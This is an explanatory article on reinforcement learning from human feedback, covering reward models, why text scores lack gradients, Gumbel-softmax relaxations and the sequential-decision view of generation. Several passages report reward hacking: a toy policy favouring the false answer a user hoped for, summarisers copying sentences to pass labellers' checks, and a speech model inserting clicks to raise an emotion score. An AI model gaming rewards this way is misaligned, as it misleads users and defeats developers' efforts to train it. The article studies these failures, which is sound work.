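# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for language generation: learning from text scores that cannot be differentiated

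## Language models and the stages of training with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to write text that people rate highly. People compare the model's texts, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Its predictions are used as a score, and the language model is trained further to raise this score. The method suits goals that are hard to state as a rule but easy to recognise in finished work, such as a good summary. It became widely known in late 2022 through ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he still revises, treats it as one component of post-training, the training that follows a model's long initial training on web text.

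In the first stage of training, calculus gives the direction in which to adjust the model after every word. Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from a person's rating of a finished text, even though the rating doesn't provide such a direction. People disagree about whether a model that earns a high score is therefore aligned with human values.

### Tokens, prompts and replies

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles as tokens. Each token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained on human choices in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token comes next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until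 it draws a special token that marks the end. The user's text is the prompt, and the whole text that the model writes in answer is the reply (many papers say "completion" or "response"). In reinforcement learning, a language model used in this way is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y* of *T* tokens,

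$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where π is the policy and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters.

Suppose a user writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, right?", when the capital is Canberra. In this example, which uses made-up probabilities, the model's first token is "Unsure" with probability 0.60 or "It's" with probability 0.40. After "Unsure" the reply ends. After "It's" comes "Canberra" with probability 0.95 or "Sydney" with probability 0.05, and then the reply ends. The three possible replies therefore have probabilities that add up to 1, with 0.60 for "Unsure", 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 for "It's Canberra", and 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 for "It's Sydney".

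The list of possible outputs is never this short for a real model. In one of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 continue a passage by just 24 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than 10¹¹² possible continuations. Nobody can score them all, so training has to use samples.

### Next-token training and gradients

Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, a companion to the textbook, puts the number of parameters in a modern language model at billions to trillions. Training changes them so that some measure of error, the loss, goes down. In pretraining, the first pass over web text, the loss is cross-entropy. For every token in the training text, one takes the probability that the model gave to that token and charges its negative logarithm:

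$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A token the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token at 0.95 adds 0.05 and a token at 0.40 adds 0.92, so the example model's loss on the text "It's Canberra" is 0.97. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that minimising this loss brings the model's distribution over texts as close as possible to the distribution that produced the training data, with the lowest possible loss reached when the two are identical.

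The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss. Estimating the entries by changing one parameter at a time would take billions of runs of the model for a single step. Backpropagation computes them all in one backward pass. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations with known derivatives, so backpropagation can use the chain rule to multiply those derivatives together, starting at the loss and working back to the earliest layer.

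The first token of the example illustrates the calculation. Suppose that one parameter *s* sets the probability *p* of "It's" through the logistic function, *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so that *p* = 0.40 corresponds to *s* = −0.41. The training text contains "It's", so the loss on that token is −log *p*. The loss changes with *p* at the rate −1/*p* = −2.5, and *p* changes with *s* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.24. The gradient is their product, −0.60. It is negative, so raising *s* lowers the loss. A step of half the gradient's size raises *s* to −0.11 and the probability of "It's" from 0.40 to 0.47. The gradient is smaller in size when the token's probability is already high. For "Canberra", at 0.95, it is only −0.05, so the step barely changes the probability.

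All of this requires text that already exists. The loss is computed from the probability the model assigns to each word in that text, so the model does not have to choose any words itself. That probability varies smoothly with the parameters.

### Imitating text and writing what a user wants

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy, which is quite plausible as the continuation of a web page. He also prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Its output named George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated fragments about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

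Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first remedy. People, or nowadays often other models, write good replies to a set of prompts, and training continues on these demonstrations with the same cross-entropy loss. Only the reply tokens count towards the loss, since the aim is to answer prompts, not predict them. The steps are much smaller than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert reports a peak step size of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. The resulting model answers questions and normally serves as the starting model for reinforcement learning.

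The model is still trained to imitate, though, which is a different aim from producing good text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) traces this gap to several causes. Cross-entropy doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. If the demonstration reads "It's Canberra", the 0.05 probability that the example model gives to "Sydney" raises the loss exactly as much as 0.05 given to a harmless variant spelling would. The loss also rewards the model for giving probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones. And the model always continues human text in training but continues its own in use, so early mistakes can lead to text unlike any it saw in training.

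*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, shows that the model with the lowest cross-entropy loss is not always the one people rate highest. The fine-tuned models began to overfit after one pass over the data, as measured by cross-entropy on held-out demonstrations. The team still trained them for 16 passes, because further passes kept improving human ratings of the replies.

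For many tasks, nobody can write the user's aim as a loss function. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of humour, where a user can clearly want a funny reply but no formula measures how funny a reply is. They describe supervised fine-tuning as copying behaviour that people approve of without identifying what makes it good, and RLHF as an attempt to infer the aim behind the approval and then optimise for it. They state that RLHF assumes a numerical reward can express the aim and a network can learn to approximate that reward.

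The paper *LIMA* proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to use, so a small set of good examples should be enough. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but he rejects the conclusion that post-training is superficial, citing base models that learned long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. His objection is fair, but it bears less directly on RLHF, since the reward in those cases came from checking answers rather than from human preferences.

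### The stages of RLHF

The standard outline of training with human feedback comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test of how well they spotted harmful text, to write example replies to about 13,000 prompts. The prompts came from the contractors themselves and from customers of OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI then used supervised fine-tuning on these prompts and replies to turn GPT-3, its large base model at the time, into the starting model.

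Next, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies for each of the 33,000 prompts in the training set, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs with a known preference per prompt. Ranking has a practical advantage over scoring, because people struggled to give consistent absolute scores in early experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues state that the preferences belonged to a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and do not equate these preferences with "human values" in any broader sense.

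The comparisons then served to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, higher for the replies that people would tend to prefer. In the Australian example, suppose the raters liked a reply that agreed with the user and disliked one that committed to nothing. A reward model fitted to their choices might give these scores, which are as invented as the raters:

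| Reply | Probability under the starting model | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" | 0.60 | 0 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.38 | 1 |
| "It's Sydney" | 0.02 | 2 |

Finally, reinforcement learning optimised the policy against the reward model, using 31,000 further prompts and no human labels. The policy generated a reply, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the example, without this penalty, the policy would score highest by always answering "It's Sydney", which is false. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the new policy's replies and refitting the reward model, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the supervised models.

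### From video games to general instructions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots before it was used for language. The aim was to teach behaviour that a person can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as how to move a robot whose joints are nothing like a human body's. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one. A network learned a reward from their choices, and a policy trained on that reward without access to the game's own score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip.

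Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, and about 5,000 choices were enough to shift the style of the continuations towards cheerful or vividly descriptive prose. For summarisation they used 60,000 choices, and the resulting models were "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the model had learned to satisfy that test as much as to summarise.

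Stiennon and colleagues started from that problem. They worked only on summaries, mainly of Reddit posts, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and put much of their effort into the labellers, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. They also gathered comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had mostly collected their summarisation comparisons during training. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the procedure to GPT-3, at up to 175 billion parameters, and to whatever tasks customers requested. Summarisation accounted for 4.2% of the prompts in their comparison data and open-ended generation for 45.6%. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it described the training as the InstructGPT method with slight differences in data collection.

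Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observe that developers took the optimisation tools from control problems, where success is clearly defined, and applied them to language, where it often isn't.

The training process has since grown more elaborate. Tülu 3, a fully documented recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, uses about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, then adds a short round of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer. According to Lambert, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, and several laboratories now train separate specialists for different skills and merge them into one model. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks takes a growing share of the computation. Human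 preferences still guide tone, style and other qualities that no program can check.

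## What makes a text objective non-differentiable

In the last stage of RLHF, the reward arrives only once the reply is complete. Pretraining uses backpropagation to find how the loss changes with every parameter, and papers often explain that the same method fails for the reward because the objective is non-differentiable. "Non-differentiable" can refer to the scorer, to the sampling of tokens, or to the average score that training is meant to raise. Only some scorers have a derivative, and sampling a token never has a useful one, but the average score has a derivative even when the scorer is a person.

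### Scores without a derivative

BLEU and ROUGE are the classic scores without a derivative. Both compare a model's text with a person's reference text, BLEU mainly in translation and ROUGE in summarisation, by counting n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the model's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Repeating a word more often than the reference does earns no extra credit, a rule known as clipping. Filipek (2025), in *TensorBLEU*, gives the full formula as

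$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right),$$

where *pₙ* is the clipped precision for n-grams of length *n*, the weights *wₙ* add up to 1, and *N* is usually 4. BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of a text shorter than its reference. ROUGE-2 measures recall instead, the share of the reference's two-word runs that appear in the model's text.

If the reference is "The capital is Canberra" and the model writes "The capital is Sydney", three of the model's four words and two of its three word pairs match. With *N* = 2, BLEU is √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71, and ROUGE-2 is 2/3, although the sentence is false. Changing the last word to "Canberra" raises both scores to 1. There is no text halfway between the two sentences, so the score has no slope. A unit test for a computer program gives an even coarser score, only pass or fail, and a person's verdict has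 no formula to differentiate.

Such a score can also be treated as a function of the model's parameters rather than of the text. Suppose a program always picks the most probable token. In the Australian example, the reply is then "Unsure", with reward 0, while the probability of "It's" is below 0.50. Just above 0.50, the reply switches to "It's Canberra" and the reward jumps to 1. The slope is zero on either side of the jump, so the gradient doesn't indicate that a higher probability would help.

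### The drawing of a token

RLHF replaces the person's verdict with the score of a neural network, called a reward model. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the usual construction, which takes a pretrained language model and replaces the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. The network looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers, for each input token, and every calculation after the lookup is smooth. The reward model is therefore differentiable with respect to the embeddings, so backpropagation can compute how the score would change if the embedding of any token in the reply shifted slightly.

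In RLHF, the calculation fails at the next step back because of the sampled token, not the reward. The policy's parameters set the token probabilities, a program draws a token, and the reward model looks up that token's embedding and computes a score. To draw the first token of the example, the program might take a random number between 0 and 1 and write "It's" if the number is below 0.40. If the number is 0.73, the token is "Unsure", and it is still "Unsure" when the probability of "It's" rises to 0.41. Because a small change in the probability doesn't change the token, the chain rule multiplies the reward model's derivative by zero. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) locates the break at the same point.

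Standard RLHF does not use the reward model's gradients, and several recent methods try to recover some of the information this discards. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, keep an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm but use the gradients to decide how much each token counts in the update. They report better results than the unmodified algorithm in all four settings they tried. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the gradients during generation to steer the model towards higher-scoring text. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, argue that information is similarly lost when developers treat language models that act as judges as black boxes, as they usually do.

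### The expected reward

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward, the average over all the replies the policy might write, weighted by their probabilities:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

Each reward *r* in this sum is a fixed number. The parameters θ affect only the probabilities, which vary smoothly, so the sum varies smoothly too. This holds whether the rewards came from a network, a unit test or a person.

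In the running example, let *q* be the probability of "It's" and *s* the probability of "Sydney" after it (so *s* is now a probability, not the parameter of the earlier calculation). The rewards are 0 for "Unsure", 1 for "It's Canberra" and 2 for "It's Sydney", which gives

$$J = (1-q)\cdot 0 + q(1-s)\cdot 1 + qs\cdot 2 = q(1+s).$$

With *q* = 0.40 and *s* = 0.05, the expected reward is 0.42. Its derivative is 1 + *s* = 1.05 with respect to *q* and *q* = 0.40 with respect to *s*. Both derivatives are positive, so a gradient step would make the model commit to an answer more often and make the false answer more likely. The three scores themselves are entries in a table and have no derivatives.

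*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) shows how easily these meanings are confused. It calls its objective non-differentiable because optimising it involves sampling from the model, but then proposes policy gradient methods, which estimate the gradient of an expected reward. The objective therefore has a gradient, but backpropagation through the samples cannot compute it.

When there are only a few possible outputs, they don't have to be sampled. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to grade texts on a numerical scale. The model first writes its reasoning, then gives a grade as a single digit. There are too many possible chains of reasoning to list, so they used a policy gradient for that part. For the grade, they averaged the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, and compared the result with the correct grade using squared error. If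 the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "4" and 0.3 to "5", the predicted grade is 4.3, and ordinary backpropagation can adjust those probabilities directly. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the method raised the Pearson correlation with the correct grades by 8.4 points over a supervised baseline.

The list of possible whole replies is too long to go through. The GPT-2 task, for example, had 10¹¹² possible continuations. The gradient of the expected reward exists, but a developer can only estimate it from a sample of replies and their scores, as policy gradient methods do.

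### Exposure bias

Researchers often give a second reason, unrelated to derivatives, for training on a model's own samples. The model continues human text in training but its own text in use. Stiennon and colleagues noted this mismatch, which Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) had already named exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. If every demonstration in the Australian example began with "It's", training would never cover what should follow "Unsure", although 60% of the model's own replies begin that way.

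Exposure bias would be a problem even if BLEU were differentiable, and a method can reduce it without scoring the whole text. Ranzato and colleagues describe one, Data as Demonstrator, which sometimes feeds the model its own previous word during training but keeps the cross-entropy loss on the reference text. The model's text and the reference can then become misaligned. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has already written "I took a walk", the loss pushes it to write "walk" again.

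Conversely, a developer could use a non-differentiable score without ever having the model continue its own writing, by scoring human-written texts and giving the better ones more weight in next-token training. Reinforcement learning deals with both problems because it samples the model's own replies and needs only the value of their scores. Ranzato and colleagues adopted it for both reasons when they trained models directly on BLEU and ROUGE.

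### Replacing the draw with a smooth approximation

The rival to reinforcement learning is to change the sampling step so that derivatives can pass through it. Such changes are called continuous relaxations.

The simplest approach is to skip the draw and feed in a mixture. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, multiplied each word's embedding by its probability and gave the network the sum as its next input. For the first token of the example, the input would be 0.60 times the vector for "Unsure" plus 0.40 times the vector for "It's". The mixture changes smoothly with the probabilities, so backpropagation works from end to end. The drawback is that the mixture doesn't represent a single word. Yuan and colleagues found that the many improbable words in a large vocabulary made the input noisy, so they dropped words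 below a threshold. They also got better results when using the trained model if they fed it the vectors of actual words instead of mixtures.

A mixture also biases the gradient, so the estimate is wrong even on average. Suppose the reply has begun with "It's", and a made-up reward model gives 1 + *m*² when the next input is a mixture with a share *m* of "Sydney" and the rest "Canberra". This matches the table for the two real words, giving 1 for "Canberra" and 2 for "Sydney". The expected reward from here is 1 + *s*, so its true slope in *s* is 1. The mixture has *m* = *s*, so its reward is 1 + *s*², with a slope of 2*s* = 0.10. The relaxed gradient has the right sign but is ten times too small. The slope would be exactly right if the reward model's output followed a straight line between the two words, but training doesn't ensure this because it uses only real words.

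Gumbel-softmax keeps the randomness of sampling. It relies on an exact method for drawing a token. For each token, take a random number *u* between 0 and 1, compute the noise *g* = −log(−log *u*) and add it to the logarithm of the token's probability. The token with the highest total wins, and every token wins with exactly its own probability. Picking the highest total is still an abrupt choice, so Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a set of weights,

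$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\right)},$$

where π*ᵢ* is the probability of token *i* and τ is a temperature. All the randomness is now in the noise, which doesn't depend on the model's parameters. With the noise held fixed, the weights are a smooth function of the probabilities.

Suppose the random numbers are 0.30 for "Unsure" and 0.70 for "It's". The totals are then −0.70 and 0.11, so "It's" wins. Its weight is 0.69 at τ = 1, 0.84 at τ = 0.5, and above 0.999 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature brings the mixture close to a real token, which reduces the bias, but it also makes the weights change steeply when two tokens nearly tie. With two tokens, the slope of a weight with respect to the difference between the totals can reach 1/(4τ), which grows without bound as τ approaches zero. Gradients become erratic, and Yuan and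 colleagues report that in practice τ usually stays at 0.5 or higher. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) describes the same tradeoff, in which a higher temperature increases the bias and lowers the variance.

A straight-through estimate uses a real token to compute the score and a mixture to compute the gradient, so the reward model receives only the kind of input it was trained on. The slope of the made-up reward model above is 0 at "Canberra" and 2 at "Sydney". The policy draws "Sydney" 5% of the time, so the average estimate is again 0.10, when the true value is 1. The estimate is wrong because the slope at a word describes the effect of tiny shifts in that word's vector, which can be quite different from the effect of switching to another word. A policy gradient is unbiased but has the extreme noise that relaxations are meant to avoid. In this example,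 a single sample gives an estimate of either −1.05 or 40, and these average to the correct value of 1.

Tejaswi and colleagues try to balance the two errors. They work with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Their method blends the mixture with the sampled token and gives the sampled token more weight where the model is less certain. This weight is the entropy of the token probabilities divided by its maximum, where entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the weight on the sampled token would be 0.97 at the first choice in the Australian example and 0.29 at the second. They justify this rule by assuming that the reward model's error grows steadily with distance from the nearest real token, which is plausible but unproven.

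### Results with reward models

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applied Gumbel-softmax with straight-through estimates to a 4-billion-parameter language model. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using at most 64 new tokens. Nel trained a classifier on 5,000 labelled reviews to provide the reward. After 250 training steps, the average reward on held-out reviews was 0.763, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, and 0.510 for PPO, the more elaborate algorithm used in InstructGPT. The gradients were also much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.003 against 0.050 for REINFORCE.

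The comparison used no human judges, so it shows only that the relaxed method raises a classifier's score quickly. That method also moved the policy much further from the starting model, to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE stayed close to zero. A fairer test would compare the methods at equal divergence. Nel also argues that, under mild conditions, Gumbel-softmax gradients never vary more than policy gradients, but the measurements don't fit this. Without the straight-through step, gradient variation was 68.44, more than a thousand times that of REINFORCE, and the reward was only 0.590.

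More evidence comes from speech synthesis, where a language model writes tokens that represent sound and other networks turn them into audio. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) describes training the language model by passing a speech recogniser's gradient back through Gumbel-softmax. This cut the rate of misread words from 1.56% to 0.78% on a Chinese test set and from 2.75% to 1.89% on an English one. The researchers also tried to set the sound quality to chosen levels. When they aimed for 2 on a five-point scale, the reward model's estimate from the tokens dropped to 2.20, but a separate quality model rated the finished audio at 3.77, close to the original 3.84, because the later networks had cleaned up the noise.

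Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, found a more harmful version of this problem when they used the same approach to make speech more emotional. The policy learned to insert mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which the reward model scored as emotional. Twenty listeners rated the speech as slightly more expressive than a fine-tuned baseline's (3.65 against 3.52) but slightly less natural (3.61 against 3.72), and the uncertainty ranges for naturalness overlap. Wang and colleagues argue that exact gradients amplify any flaw in the reward model. They may be right, but they didn't train with a policy gradient on the same flawed reward model, so the experiment can't show that the relaxed method amplifies flaws more. With a more robust reward model, both ratings were higher than the baseline's.

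For text, Tejaswi and colleagues report a 70% relative improvement over a widely used reinforcement learning method for diffusion models. They used the reward gradients to produce better texts and then fine-tuned the model on those texts, so they never used the reward gradient to update the model's parameters directly. All these studies are small compared with the training of a leading chat model, and none shows that a relaxation stays accurate over replies thousands of tokens long.

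### When reinforcement learning is necessary

Text generation needs reinforcement learning when there are too many possible replies to list and the scorer returns only a number. BLEU, unit tests and human raters are all scorers of this kind, and so is a reward model that a developer can reach only through another company's interface. The language model can then learn from the scores of sampled replies, through a policy gradient or a close relative such as fine-tuning on the best samples. Alternatively, developers can train a differentiable network to imitate the scorer. RLHF does this when it fits a reward model, although it then uses only the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning isn't needed for next-token training on a fixed text, or for a task with so few possible outputs that a program can add up the expected reward exactly.

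Replacing discrete tokens with continuous ones doesn't make the objective differentiable if the scorer has no derivative. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) let language models reason in Gumbel-softmax mixtures instead of words, but still trained them with a policy gradient because the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. Compared with reasoning in ordinary tokens, accuracy rose by 0.13 points for a single attempt and by 2.19 points when one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough.

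A developer who has the weights of a learned reward model can replace reinforcement learning with a relaxation, if they accept some bias and the extra memory needed to store mixtures. In Nel's version, the reward model must also share the policy's vocabulary. Reinforcement learning remains the usual choice partly because it has few requirements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same estimator works with a preference model, a unit test, a mathematical verifier or a fixed rule, so a laboratory can combine these without changing its algorithm. However, the estimator is noisy, and a single score for a long reply doesn't show which tokens earned it.

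## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

The credit assignment problem is to work out which tokens contributed to a reply's score. Reinforcement learning has long faced this problem in games, where a single win or loss can follow hundreds of moves. The field usually describes such tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are series of choices whose consequences may come much later.

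### States, actions and rewards in text

At each step of an MDP, an agent is in some state and chooses an action. It receives a reward, which may be zero, and a transition rule determines the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Chaudhari and colleagues apply this framework to text generation. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The Markov property holds because the state contains the whole history.

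*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) also specifies that a reply ends when the policy draws the end token. The reply then receives its score, and the process enters a state with no further rewards. Every earlier token has a reward of zero.

| Part of the MDP | In text generation | In the Australian example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far | The user's question, then the question plus "It's" |
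| Action | The next token | "Unsure" or "It's", then "Canberra" or "Sydney" |
| Policy | The model's next-token probabilities | 0.60 and 0.40, then 0.95 and 0.05 |
| Transition | Append the token | "It's" joins the end of the text |
| Reward | Zero until the end, then the score | 0, 1 or 2 |

Text generation is an unusual MDP. It has a very large number of actions, with 32,000 possible tokens at every step for Meta's LLaMA. The states are pieces of text, and Chaudhari and colleagues consider pretraining necessary for a model to represent them well enough to start learning.

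The transitions are certain and known in advance. Adding "It's" to a given prompt always produces the same text, whereas a robot that repeats a movement may slip the second time. A developer can therefore return to any point in a reply and have the model continue from there as many times as they like.

Many MDPs also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 for each step of delay. This keeps the total finite in a process that never ends. Han and Hu use no discount because replies end. A discount of 0.99 per token would shrink the reward for a 500-token reply to 0.7% of its size at the first token, which would favour short replies whenever the reward is positive.

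Finally, the human feedback covers whole replies only. A rater who prefers "It's Canberra" to "Unsure" gives no separate opinion on "It's".

### The whole reply as one action

Because the reward comes only at the end and the transitions are deterministic, one can also treat the whole reply as a single action. The model sees a prompt, picks one reply from an enormous list, and receives a score, which ends the task. This one-step problem is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, where each pull pays out at once. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard RLHF papers formulate the task this way but optimise it with PPO, an algorithm designed for many-step problems. It also reports the opposing argument from two earlier papers, *ReMax* and *Back to Basics*, that this mismatch makes PPO a poor fit for RLHF and that simpler REINFORCE-style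 algorithms perform better.

The sequential view mainly adds two quantities that a developer can compute, value and advantage. The value *V* of a state is the expected reward if the policy continues from there. At the start of the Australian example, the value is the expected reward of the whole task, 0.42. After "It's" it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05, and after "Unsure" it is 0.

The advantage of a token is how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at the same point. Because the next state is certain and no reward comes before the end, it equals the change in value that the token causes:

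$$A(y_t) = V(x, y_1, \dots, y_t) - V(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where the value of a finished reply is simply its reward.

| Token | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" | 0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| "It's" | 0.42 | 1.05 | +0.63 |
| "Canberra" | 1.05 | 1 | −0.05 |
| "Sydney" | 1.05 | 2 | +0.95 |

The advantages along a reply add up to its reward minus the starting value. "It's Canberra" scores 1, which is 0.58 above the starting value, and this total splits into 0.63 for "It's" and −0.05 for "Canberra". Nearly all the credit belongs to the decision to answer at all. The advantages also carry over the fault in the learned reward, since "Sydney" gets the highest one. (If the objective includes a penalty for drift, the best policy's own token probabilities encode these quantities, a result that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, use to rank replies without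 a separate reward model.)

A policy gradient averages, over sampled replies, the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by a weight. In the single-action view the weight is the reward of the whole reply. In the sequential view each token has its own advantage as its weight. Han and Hu give both forms:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(y_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right].$$

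The two expressions are equal, and the example confirms this for *q*, the probability of "It's". In the sum over whole replies, "It's Canberra" contributes 0.38 × 1/0.40 = 0.95, "It's Sydney" contributes 0.02 × 2/0.40 = 0.10 and "Unsure" contributes nothing, for a total of 1.05. In the sum over first tokens, which uses their advantages, "It's" contributes 0.63 and "Unsure" contributes 0.42, again for a total of 1.05. The contribution from "Unsure" is positive because raising *q* makes this below-average choice rarer. When the reward comes only at the end, the sequential view doesn't change which way training pushes the model on average.

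### Where the two views part

The two views give different updates on a single sample, such as "It's Canberra". If a developer subtracts the starting value from the reward, the single-action view raises the probability of both tokens with a weight of 0.58. The advantages raise the probability of "It's" with a weight of 0.63 and slightly lower that of "Canberra". The difference averages out over many samples, but updates that use the advantages are less noisy.

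However, this benefit requires knowing the values. PPO trains a second network to predict them from unfinished replies, but Han and Hu say such predictions are often difficult. Several newer algorithms instead give every token in a reply the same weight, usually the reply's reward minus the average reward of other replies to the same prompt. They still use the MDP's token-by-token probabilities but do not divide the credit among tokens.

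The penalty for moving away from the starting model can also be applied token by token. In standard PPO implementations, each token's penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability under the starting model. Suppose training has raised the probability of "It's" from 0.40 to 0.50 and that of "Sydney" after it from 0.05 to 0.10. For the reply "It's Sydney", the logarithms are 0.223 and 0.693. Their sum, 0.916, is also the logarithm for the whole reply, whose probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.05. The total penalty is therefore the same, but the training algorithm can now evaluate each token using only its own penalty and those of later tokens, because choosing "Sydney" can't affect the penalty already applied to "It's".

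The views differ more when the model learns from replies generated by a slightly different policy. This happens whenever a developer makes several updates on one batch of samples. Han and Hu add that it also happens without such reuse, because laboratories often generate text with one program and train with another, and the two programs can compute different probabilities from identical parameters. The usual correction weights each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. PPO clips this ratio to a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, to keep a single update from changing the policy too much.

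In the example, the ratio is 1.25 for "It's" and 0.95 for "Canberra", whose probability has fallen from 0.95 to 0.90. The ratio for the whole reply is their product, 1.18. A limit of 1.2 on the ratio therefore affects "It's" if it applies to each token, but has no effect if it applies to the whole reply.

In long replies the product of the token ratios can become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of just 1.01, the reply has a ratio of about 21,000. Han and Hu warn that a few such replies can dominate a batch's average. Using token-level ratios avoids this but optimises a slightly different quantity, because they correct the choice at each state but not how often the new policy reaches that state. In the example, this substitute objective gives a gain of 0.125 from the update, while the true expected reward rises from 0.42 to 0.50 × 1.10 = 0.55, a gain of 0.13. The 0.005 difference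 arises because the substitute uses the old policy's 40% probability of reaching the state after "It's" instead of the new policy's 50%. The error is small here because the policies are close, and it grows as they become more different.

### The case for finer rewards

Unlike the single-action view, the sequential view also allows rewards before the end of the reply. Zhong and colleagues argue that such rewards make the search for a good reply far shorter. In their example, each token's reward is the logarithm of the probability that a strong model gives it, and a reply's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. With a vocabulary of *A* tokens and replies of *H* tokens, a learner given only these sums may have to try all *A*ᴴ replies.

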